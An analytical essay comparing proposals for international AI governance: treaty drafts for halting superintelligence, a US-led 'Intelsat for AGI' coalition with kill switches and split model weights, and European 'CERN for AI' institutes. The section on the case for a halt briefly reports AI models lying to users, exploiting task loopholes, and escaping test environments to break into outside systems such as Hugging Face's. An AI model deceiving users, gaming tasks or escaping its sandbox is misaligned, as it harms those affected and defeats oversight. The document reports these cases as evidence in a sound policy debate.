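Miotti's draft also has a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, but it begins regulating development at $10^{21}$, a tenth of MIRI's starting level. It would ban possessing and using systems above the upper limit as well as making them. Read literally, this would have outlawed GPT-4 when hundreds of millions of people could already use it. MIRI's approach is more practical, although it leaves more dangerous models in circulation.

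The older draft does not ban research into better training methods and instead requires a review of its limits at least once a year in Geneva. It also forbids human-level AI, however little compute it takes to build. This covers systems that a compute limit would miss, but governments would have to agree on what counts as human-level. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the draft depends mostly on its numerical limits.

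### The argument for stopping early and everywhere

The case for a halt starts from the claim that alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, remains unsolved for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was not yet a plan for solving it, as Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports. Scher and colleagues note that developers cannot read a model's goals from its weights or set its goals by editing the weights by hand. Current models also sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

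These failures are good evidence that developers have not yet solved alignment, but they don't show that developers will fail to do so before superintelligence arrives. Developers find such faults partly by building and testing models. Some incidents also have ordinary causes. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, but it attributed the models' internet access to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner and did not think they had deliberately tried to escape.

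Scher and colleagues reply that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. Governments do insist on far lower risks from nuclear power. But the 10% is a guess, and many experts would choose a lower number. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, only 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A halt would also delay any benefits of advanced AI, such as new medical treatments, so a government that believed the risk was 1% might reasonably decide against it.

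Supporters of a halt share the worry behind MAGIC that a training run may produce a dangerous system without warning. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they propose limiting compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. They want development to stop well before models become dangerous because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it or train another.

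This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not determine where the limit should be. Companies have released many models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit as a margin against better algorithms. But their ban on research is meant to stop most of that improvement, so the better the ban worked, the higher the limit could safely be. A limit of $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP would interfere less with existing development but leave a smaller margin if the research ban failed.

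The next claim is that the halt must apply everywhere, because anyone who builds superintelligence endangers everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. They agree with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that stopping alone would help China. That objection applies only to a unilateral halt, so it doesn't weaken the case for a treaty.

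A harder problem for them is that some builders may be safer than others. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a reckless one has a 50% chance. Both endanger everyone, but it matters a lot which builds it first, and a treaty that stopped only the careful developer would make the world more dangerous. Careful work would also be worth exempting if it reduced the risk far enough. The comparison with alchemists works only if everybody is almost certain to fail. Scher and colleagues base their appeal to governments on a risk of only 10%, and at that level a government might well prefer building superintelligence itself to trusting a treaty.

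Someone who accepts all these claims might still doubt that governments will agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their plan. They expect attitudes to change once leaders understand the danger. That may happen, but Amodei takes the danger seriously and still opposes a pause. Others in the industry object mainly to stopping alone. According to the British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

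### Short pauses, automated research and abuse of power

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They add that countries would need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Their strongest point is that leaders can shorten a long halt if research goes well but might struggle to renew a short one after companies had prepared to restart. However, many successive governments would have to keep supporting a long halt, and the paper gives little reason to expect that they would.

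AI systems might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and it is a major focus of Anthropic's safety research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while better ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also need to be trustworthy, or their developers would need a way to get useful work out of untrustworthy ones.

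These are good reasons not to rely entirely on automated research, but they don't show that it will fail. It's often easier to check an idea than to come up with it, so people might be able to use research from an AI they did not fully trust. The treaty would allow this, because existing models could keep running and help with alignment research during the halt. If they were good at it, a pause of a few years might achieve what Scher and colleagues expect to take decades.

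The treaty would also give governments new powers that they could abuse. They would gather AI chips at monitored sites, watch training runs and track researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies alone employ about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, though their home governments could supervise. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest transparency, narrow legal powers and international supervision as safeguards.

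Their comparison depends on someone aligning a superintelligence, which they think is unlikely on the current path. If the builders would lose control anyway, the main benefit of the treaty is preventing extinction, and the fear of a dictator adds little to the case for it. The treaty's own dangers would exist either way. An authoritarian government could, for example, use a list of restricted research topics as an excuse to monitor or imprison scientists it already disliked. This is a reason to put the safeguards in the treaty's text, though not a decisive objection if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10%.

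### How the halt would end

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, as well as a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The halt could therefore end with the creation of something like MAGIC. Much of the disagreement with Hausenloy and colleagues is about whether to create the laboratory before or after researchers have learned how to make its work safe.

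Miotti's 2023 treaty would let its agency lift the limit after finding compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. That would give the agency the same conflict of interest as MAGIC. The MIRI draft would require the United States and China to agree before the council raised the limit. That protects against a hasty decision, but either government could keep the halt going for reasons unrelated to safety, such as expecting to lose the race that followed. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would have the opposite problem, because one impatient government could end it.

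*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys how existing agreements end, lists possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI, and grades those conditions against several criteria. It treats ending an agreement as one way of relaxing it, and governments could also raise the limits in steps. The paper considers agreements enforced through sanctions or the UN Security Council, and others in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding the key. Such keys would make a small relaxation less risky, because any member could quickly reverse it after seeing signs of danger.

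All of these conditions ask whether superintelligence has become safe enough to build. Governments would also have to consider what might happen while they waited, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of resuming development themselves. Suppose that resuming openly after $t$ years would carry a chance $r_t$ of catastrophe. In the following year there is a chance $h$ that a secret project builds superintelligence first, with a higher chance $q$ of catastrophe. Leaving aside the benefits of AI, waiting another year reduces the overall risk if

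$$r_t - r_{t+1} > h(q - r_{t+1}).$$

If a year of research would lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI from 10% to 9%, and a secret project that built it would cause catastrophe half the time, waiting a year is safer only if the chance of a secret project succeeding that year is below about 2.4%. A halt could therefore stop being worthwhile before anyone had solved alignment, either because research had stalled or because cheating had become too easy. A treaty should probably require its members to review both the progress of research and the ease of cheating.

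### The campaign for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Miotti noted in Persuasion, an online magazine, that the signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

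The statement includes no compute limit or inspection system, so its signatories need not support anything as strict as the MIRI draft. A person could oppose superintelligence and still want companies to keep training models well above $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the 64% does not show support for stopping those models.

The campaign grew in 2026, but many people worried about AI want a slowdown rather than a ban. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to work with other countries on ways to slow AI development if necessary, Berliner Zeitung reports. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in September, Senator Bernie Sanders said this was not enough. He urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty that would temporarily halt advanced AI and prevent superintelligence, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders echoes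 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on slowing down development*.

Miotti went further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), claiming that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. This seems too strong, because a slower pace would give safety researchers more time. But he is right that a slowdown alone lets companies reach superintelligence eventually, whether or not the research has succeeded.

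Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, drafted a British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. The bill would ban superintelligence, restrict "precursors" that could contribute to it, and commit Britain to seeking an international prohibition. More than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called this one unlikely to get much further.

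Later that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause development of systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. This limit is ten times MIRI's, and the pause could be much shorter. The ban on superintelligence would continue after the pause, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

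Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill is vulnerable to this objection because it would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and models that write most of a developer's code might well qualify. With prison sentences at stake, companies would need a much clearer test of which systems the bill covers.

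The American bill is still in committee, and Trump opposes binding regulation of AI. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

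## A US-led coalition that builds AGI together

MAGIC and the MIRI draft would require the United States to give up its lead in AI. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a treaty under which the country would keep most of that lead. The United States and eight allies would build AGI together and try to stop anyone else from building it first. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run the first global network of communications satellites.

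*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, explains the core idea, which is that giving other countries real influence over a few important decisions should secure most of the benefits of an international project. The United States could make the other decisions, which would keep the project quick and make Washington more likely to agree to it.

### The members and the bargain

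The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five form the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, so they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are home to essential parts of the chip industry. For example, nobody else can currently replace the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips.

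Taiwan, whose company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder. MacAskill hopes that leaving it out would make China more willing to join, though people disagree about whether the plan needs China at all. Taiwan could buy a share later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for providing chip factories. Taiwan would still have less say than New Zealand, despite being the most important supplier.

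The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the models they built, rather than run its own laboratory as MAGIC would. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence.

Members could train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP outside the project only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC and MIRI proposals. A month-long run of that size would take about 965,000 chips instead of 965, so the rule would affect only the largest developers. MacAskill wants to restrict the most dangerous ability and leave companies free to develop others. But AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and it's hard to see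 how a company could train such a large general model without making it useful for AI research, so the condition might amount to a ban in practice.

A country outside the coalition could still be "in good standing" if it verifiably stayed below the limit and did not attack members, online or otherwise. It would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise from members not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other non-members.

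MacAskill would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. Suppose the founders take none of this, every other UN member qualifies, and the project makes a trillion dollars a year in profit. Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would receive about 270 million dollars a year, or 27,000 dollars per person. China would receive about 10 billion dollars, or 7 dollars per person, in return for giving up the chance to build AGI itself. Profits might be far larger, but the proportions would be the same. The money is therefore a strong inducement for countries that could never build AGI, but a weak one for China, the country most able to compete. China would probably care more about trade and access to models.

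### Why a coalition

MacAskill compares the plan with a project run by the US government alone, with private development under regulation, and with a project led by the UN.

His main objection to a US-only project is that a single leader might use superintelligence to become a dictator. He thinks a coalition of democracies is safer, partly because each member would demand protection from the others and partly because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to seize power, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.09%. But the chances are not independent, since similar political movements often rise in several democracies at once. A bigger problem is that the argument applies only to decisions the coalition makes jointly, and the United States would make most decisions without needing the others.

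A coalition would also be more legitimate than a US-only project, and pooling resources might give it a larger lead. But MacAskill expects it to be more bureaucratic and to have more trouble keeping secrets. A commenter on an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, an earlier Forethought report, suspected that an international project could not stop its technology from spreading, and thought this alone might make it undesirable. Limiting the founders to close allies would reduce that risk but not remove it.

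Compared with private companies, the project would have a better chance of a temporary monopoly, which would let it slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. The larger training runs are supposed to increase its lead. If rivals' largest runs grow by a factor of $g$ each year, a project whose runs are $k$ times larger is ahead by roughly

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

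If training compute grows fourfold a year, about the rate in the early 2020s, runs three times larger would give the coalition a lead of nine or ten months, and runs ten times larger would give it a lead of about 20 months. The larger runs could also bring AGI forward by the same amount.

MacAskill accepts this trade and defends it in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He expects much more safety research to get done once AI systems can do the work, so he values an extra month after that point more than one before it. He thinks developers could control such systems, or pay them, even if they were not perfectly aligned. Someone who doubts this has good reason to prefer the MIRI draft, because MacAskill's plan would sooner produce AI systems that can do research but can't be trusted. His treaty also doesn't require members to use the lead for a pause. They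 would agree later on a policy for when it was safe to continue.

MacAskill concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. He prefers the coalition because governments are more likely to create it, it would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, and a Security Council deadlock could not stop it as easily.

He holds these views tentatively. Besides bureaucracy and concentrated power, he worries about how unusual the arrangement would be. He has also become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will produce relatively modest progress, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both would make a monopoly less necessary and regulated companies more attractive. A summary of an interview with him, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters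 even more than you think*, describes the project mainly as safer than a US-only one, not necessarily as ideal.

### How the votes would work

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would have no vote.

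Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, what principles the AI must follow, when to release a model or its weights, which countries are in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty.

At first, however, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. Let $x$ be the percentage points of equity that non-founding countries have bought, and let $s$ be 10 if countries in good standing can vote with their reserved equity and 0 if they can't. The US share of the votes is then

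$$\frac{52}{67 + s + x},$$

which is below two-thirds only if $s + x$ is greater than 11.

| Who votes | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that have bought all 23 points | 57.8% | No |
| All of these | 52% | No |

MacAskill does not make clear whether the reserved equity carries votes. He says only countries get voting rights, which might include countries in good standing, but his draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. If the reserved equity has no votes, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States needed anyone's support. If companies bought 12 points first, only 11 would be left, and the United States would never need another country's support.

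The United States could also prevent its own share from falling. Refusing a country that is willing to pay to join counts as a major decision, so the United States could use its initial two-thirds share to keep out countries whose purchases would take it below two-thirds.

A further rule in MacAskill's summary of the plan would solve this problem by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. Six of the nine would have to consent, so the United States would need five allies from the first day, and any four allies could block it. But the draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but without the rule the allies would start with no formal power.

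### Kill switches and split weights

Voting rules would not help much if the United States simply took over the data centres once they had produced AGI. MacAskill wants half of the project's computing power located in other founding countries, and adds two technical safeguards.

The first is a set of kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use to shut down the data centres. He does not specify how many leaders would have to agree. If one were enough, Dutch leaders could stop the project during an unrelated trade dispute. If each of nine leaders had a 2% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or for a bad reason, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 17% per year. Requiring several leaders to agree would make this less likely, but would also give a government that was taking over more time to disconnect the switches in its own territory.

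MacAskill admits that the United States plausibly would not accept the switches. He suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half, its allies could halve the computing power available to a breakaway American project. With training runs growing fourfold a year, that would set the project back by about six months. The delay could be longer if the allies also stopped supplying chips.

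The second safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project could treat the decryption key as a number $K$ and choose a random polynomial of degree five,

$$f(z) = K + a_1 z + a_2 z^2 + a_3 z^3 + a_4 z^4 + a_5 z^5,$$

with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. The nine founders would receive the values $f(1)$ to $f(9)$. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders could combine their values to work out $f(0)$, which is the key. Five values are consistent with every possible key, so five founders working together would learn nothing about it.

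This protects stored weights very well. However, a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and training changes the weights constantly, so a government that controlled the building could try to copy them while the model was in use. Chips can be designed to hide the weights even from the machine's owner, but people with physical access have defeated such protections before. Split weights and kill switches would therefore make a takeover slower and more obvious, but the allies would still need a way to respond to it.

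### What happened to Intelsat

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Johnson recommended in a report a Moon landing and a global satellite network. The United States was already ahead in communications satellites and hoped to win over developing countries by including them.

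The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, mostly for traffic between rich countries. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in August 1962 to prevent an AT&T monopoly. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. The US government then negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The US government kept the talks out of the UN because it feared Soviet delays and did not want each country to have one vote.

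Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar report that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Later members could together hold at most 17% of the votes, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. A share of 60.1% could therefore have fallen to $60.1 \times 0.83 = 49.9\%$, less than a majority. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the American share as 61.0%. That could have fallen only to 50.6%, close to the reported minimum, so 60.1% is probably a slip.

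The United States' majority of the votes let it decide ordinary questions. Fourteen more important kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. Britain had 8.4 points, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each, so the United States needed more than one ally. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so with their support the United States could then outvote a united Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

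This rule protected allies more than a simple two-thirds requirement would have, because the United States could never satisfy the rule alone, however large its share. MacAskill could fix his draft by copying the rule, so that major decisions might need, for example, the support of the United States and of countries holding half of all the other votes.

In return for accepting American control at first, the allies got a promise to renegotiate. The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for a permanent one but stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so delay suited the United States. The replacement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in February 1973 and barred any board member from casting more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either at least four board members with two-thirds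 of the votes, or all but three of the board members regardless of their votes. The United States could still prevent the first kind of majority on its own, but it needed three other members to help it prevent the second. Comsat also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

The United States used its control of rockets to defend Intelsat's near-monopoly. *NSAM 338*, a 1965 presidential directive, supported a single global system and allowed the government to withhold space technology from other countries. When France and West Germany asked NASA to launch their Symphonie satellites, NASA insisted that the satellites be experimental. This gave European governments another reason to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later won a large part of the commercial launch market. A coalition that withholds chips to protect its monopoly on AGI could encourage rival chip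 industries in the same way.

The United States eventually opened Intelsat's market to competition in 1984, when President Reagan approved separate international satellite systems in the White House's *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems*. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports in *Telecommunications* (2004) that PanAmSat began launching competing satellites in 1988 and that fibre-optic cables took more of the business. Competitors complained that Intelsat had legal immunity and often paid no tax, while Intelsat's managers found decision-making among governments too slow. Intelsat had 148 member countries when it became a private company in July 2001.

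### How well the comparison holds

The comparison with Intelsat is strongest on how such an organisation might start. Like satellites, AGI would have large commercial uses, and the United States has the lead. Intelsat also shows that a small group can move quickly. It went from an American law to a signed agreement in two years, and to a satellite launch less than a year later. The US government had hardly considered how an international system would work before Congress passed the law.

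The comparison is weaker on why the members would stay together. The United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and to build or allow ground stations, because an international telephone call needs equipment at both ends. Its satellite network would have had little value without foreign partners, whereas an American AGI could be enormously valuable without them, and the temptation to leave would grow as the project got closer to success.

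Intelsat could also tolerate competition. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, remained small, and it would not have endangered anyone if it had grown. MacAskill's project, by contrast, needs its monopoly to last until it has dealt with the risks of AGI. Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted more than a decade, which might be long enough for MacAskill's project, but it lasted that long only because potential rivals lacked the technology.

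AGI's military value is a further difficulty. Armed forces built their own satellite systems for secret communications, so most of the sensitive technology could stay outside Intelsat. Even then, US export controls made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Members of an AGI coalition could not easily separate civilian from military technology, because the same AGI could design drugs and plan cyberattacks. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving only a few founders full access to the technology.

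They also point out that the US government developed much of the early satellite technology and owned all the American rockets. By contrast, private companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips. Comsat is a partial precedent, since Congress created it to stop the leading private developer, AT&T, from taking over the market. But AT&T had only an experimental satellite programme to lose, while the leading AI companies have products that more than a billion people use. MacAskill would offer companies contracts, funding for larger training runs and the chance to buy equity. A company that did not win a contract would gain much less from the plan.

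The promise to renegotiate might also be worth less this time. MacAskill's treaty would be interim, with a permanent replacement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could look forward to a better deal. If AGI made the United States much more powerful, the other coalition members would renegotiate from a weaker position than when they joined.

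The allies' best chance to secure their influence is therefore at the beginning. They have more leverage now than in the 1960s, when European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they lacked the technology. Today the United States depends on allies for chips and the machines that make them. MacAskill suggests the allies agree on terms among themselves before approaching Washington. They could threaten to withhold supplies, sell to China, close their markets to American AI or build a competing "Airbus for AGI", after the European company that broke Boeing's dominance in airliners.

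MacAskill also lists reasons for the United States to join willingly, such as access to foreign researchers, secure chip supplies and shared costs. If other countries and companies bought all the equity for sale, the United States would pay about 58% of the costs. On a trillion-dollar training run, which he thinks possible by the end of the decade, that would save it about $420 billion.

MacAskill thinks the project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They would then make much larger sacrifices to secure the technology, and allies' threats would be more believable. But these leaders would also see more value in controlling AGI alone. By the time they were convinced, the United States might already have enough chips to build AGI without its allies.

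## A shared research institute without a monopoly

Allies of the United States could also pool their money, chips and researchers in a shared institute, without trying to stop American or Chinese companies from building AI. People usually call this a "CERN for AI", because CERN's members share particle accelerators near Geneva that would be too expensive for any one of them. The institute should be easier to start than the other designs, because its members don't need to get their rivals' consent or inspect those rivals. For the same reason, it can't end the race between developers.

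### One name for several aims

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the many competing descriptions of a CERN for AI into five concepts. It proposes comparing their value with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for examining how strong a firm's competitors are, how easily new ones could enter the market, whether customers could switch to substitutes, and how much bargaining power suppliers and customers have.

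The aims differ a lot. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, wants an international body to study AI's risks so that regulators can act on its findings. Demis Hassabis once said the world would need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the CERN name for a merger of the leading AI projects into one highly secure project, which would be closer to MAGIC. In Europe, the name often stands for independence from American technology. In 2021, the head of the German AI Association was calling for a European CERN for AI, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*.

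Porter's questions have very different answers for these aims. An institute that offered frontier models to its members' companies would compete with firms that were investing about $320 billion a year in 2025. It would depend on Nvidia for chips, and its intended customers could buy an American model or download a free one instead. An institute for safety research would face much less competition, because a company earns little from a discovery that makes everyone's AI safer. But it would depend on AI companies for access to their best models, as the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would. Public funding therefore seems easiest to justify for safety research, although the main European proposals also include building models.

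### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the most detailed design. The proposed institute would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable and understandable, scale up the most promising approaches, and develop applications and hardware.

The proposed institute would borrow much of its structure from ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A Programme Director would have three months to defend a research plan in front of independent experts, then have wide freedom to run it for five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would do the less sensitive research, and the institute's own staff would do the rest at a secure central site. Many countries could therefore host part of the work without weakening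 security for the most dangerous part.

A board of political representatives, one from each member country, would control the institute. It would appoint the Executive Director, set the terms of membership, and approve large training projects and the release of important models. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it had invested. The founders would negotiate the size of the weighted supermajority needed for major decisions. The European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat.

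Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians:

- The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institute was keeping to its purpose, and publish parts of its audits. It would also write a plan for adding checks and balances as AI became more capable.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to scale up a programme or release a model. It would help to write the institute's safety rules and check that staff followed them.

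Neither board could stop anything itself, so member governments could train a model even if the experts warned that it was too dangerous. In one place, the blueprint says the Executive Director must approve the plan for new checks and balances, which would let directors block rules meant to constrain them. Elsewhere it leaves final approval to the political board alone, which is more sensible.

Full members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They could vote and would have access to sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and could use only the institute's less sensitive work. Petropoulos and colleagues want clear procedures for suspending or expelling a member that leaks technology or deliberately obstructs the institute.

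Petropoulos and colleagues would make the institute a Joint Undertaking, a body the EU can set up for joint research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU governments can create one without ratifying a new treaty, by adopting a regulation that the Commission proposes. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A Joint Undertaking can also accept private money and set its own salaries.

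The drawback of this faster route is that the institute would not be an intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have votes in the institute, but only EU governments could change the law that established it. A Joint Undertaking could also struggle to recruit. EuroHPC had only 36 staff when EU auditors reviewed its 2023 accounts, and EuroHPC blamed the shortage partly on difficulty finding specialists.

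The budget of €30–35 billion over three years comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the International Center for Future Generations. About €25 billion of it would go on data centres. The EU and national governments would pay much of the total, and companies would contribute in return for benefits such as secure computing or a share in patents. Petropoulos and colleagues admit that this money would not sustain the institute for long, since AI chips last about four years.

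### A partnership of "bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar partnership that need not be centred on the EU. Charles Martinet of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative was the lead drafter, and the 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio. The partnership's members would be "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but can't keep up with the frontier alone. The blueprint does not list them.

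Its main purpose is sovereignty. Countries that rely on American or Chinese AI risk losing access, having their data stolen or paying whatever the supplier asks. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues think only a joint project would let these countries reach the frontier at an affordable cost while keeping control of the technology.

The proposal leaves most questions of governance, including voting, to the founders. It suggests a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, so that enough talented people work in the same place. Member governments would supervise appointed managers without running the project day to day. Countries could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might get rights to the models in proportion to their contributions.

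According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. If each of those 79,000 chips sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second for a month, together they would perform about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about four times the estimated total used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Abecassis and colleagues expect existing and planned chips to be enough for a frontier model within a few years, but say that staying at the frontier would probably take much more investment.

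They are more optimistic about researchers. Of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes anyone who left Canada for California twenty years ago, and the most-cited scientists are not necessarily the engineers who know how to train the largest models. Some emigrants might return for a good salary and a public mission, though the figure doesn't show how many.

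The bridge powers could instead wait and use models whose weights other developers release. Abecassis and colleagues say that released models trail the best closed ones by more than six months overall, but by only about three months in certain abilities. If that gap persisted, tens of billions of euros would be a lot to pay for a few months' advantage. They reply that governments may forbid the release of more dangerous models, and that the partnership would insure against this. Some evidence supports this worry. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in December 2026 that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

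The partnership would also be another competitor in the race. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* argues that a non-profit laboratory is better protected from pressure to release models quickly. It would have no shareholders, but its member governments would have joined for fear of falling behind and might push it just as hard. Abecassis and colleagues hope that responsible work would attract researchers and so make other laboratories more careful. That could happen, though a rival that paid more could still hire most of the people it needed.

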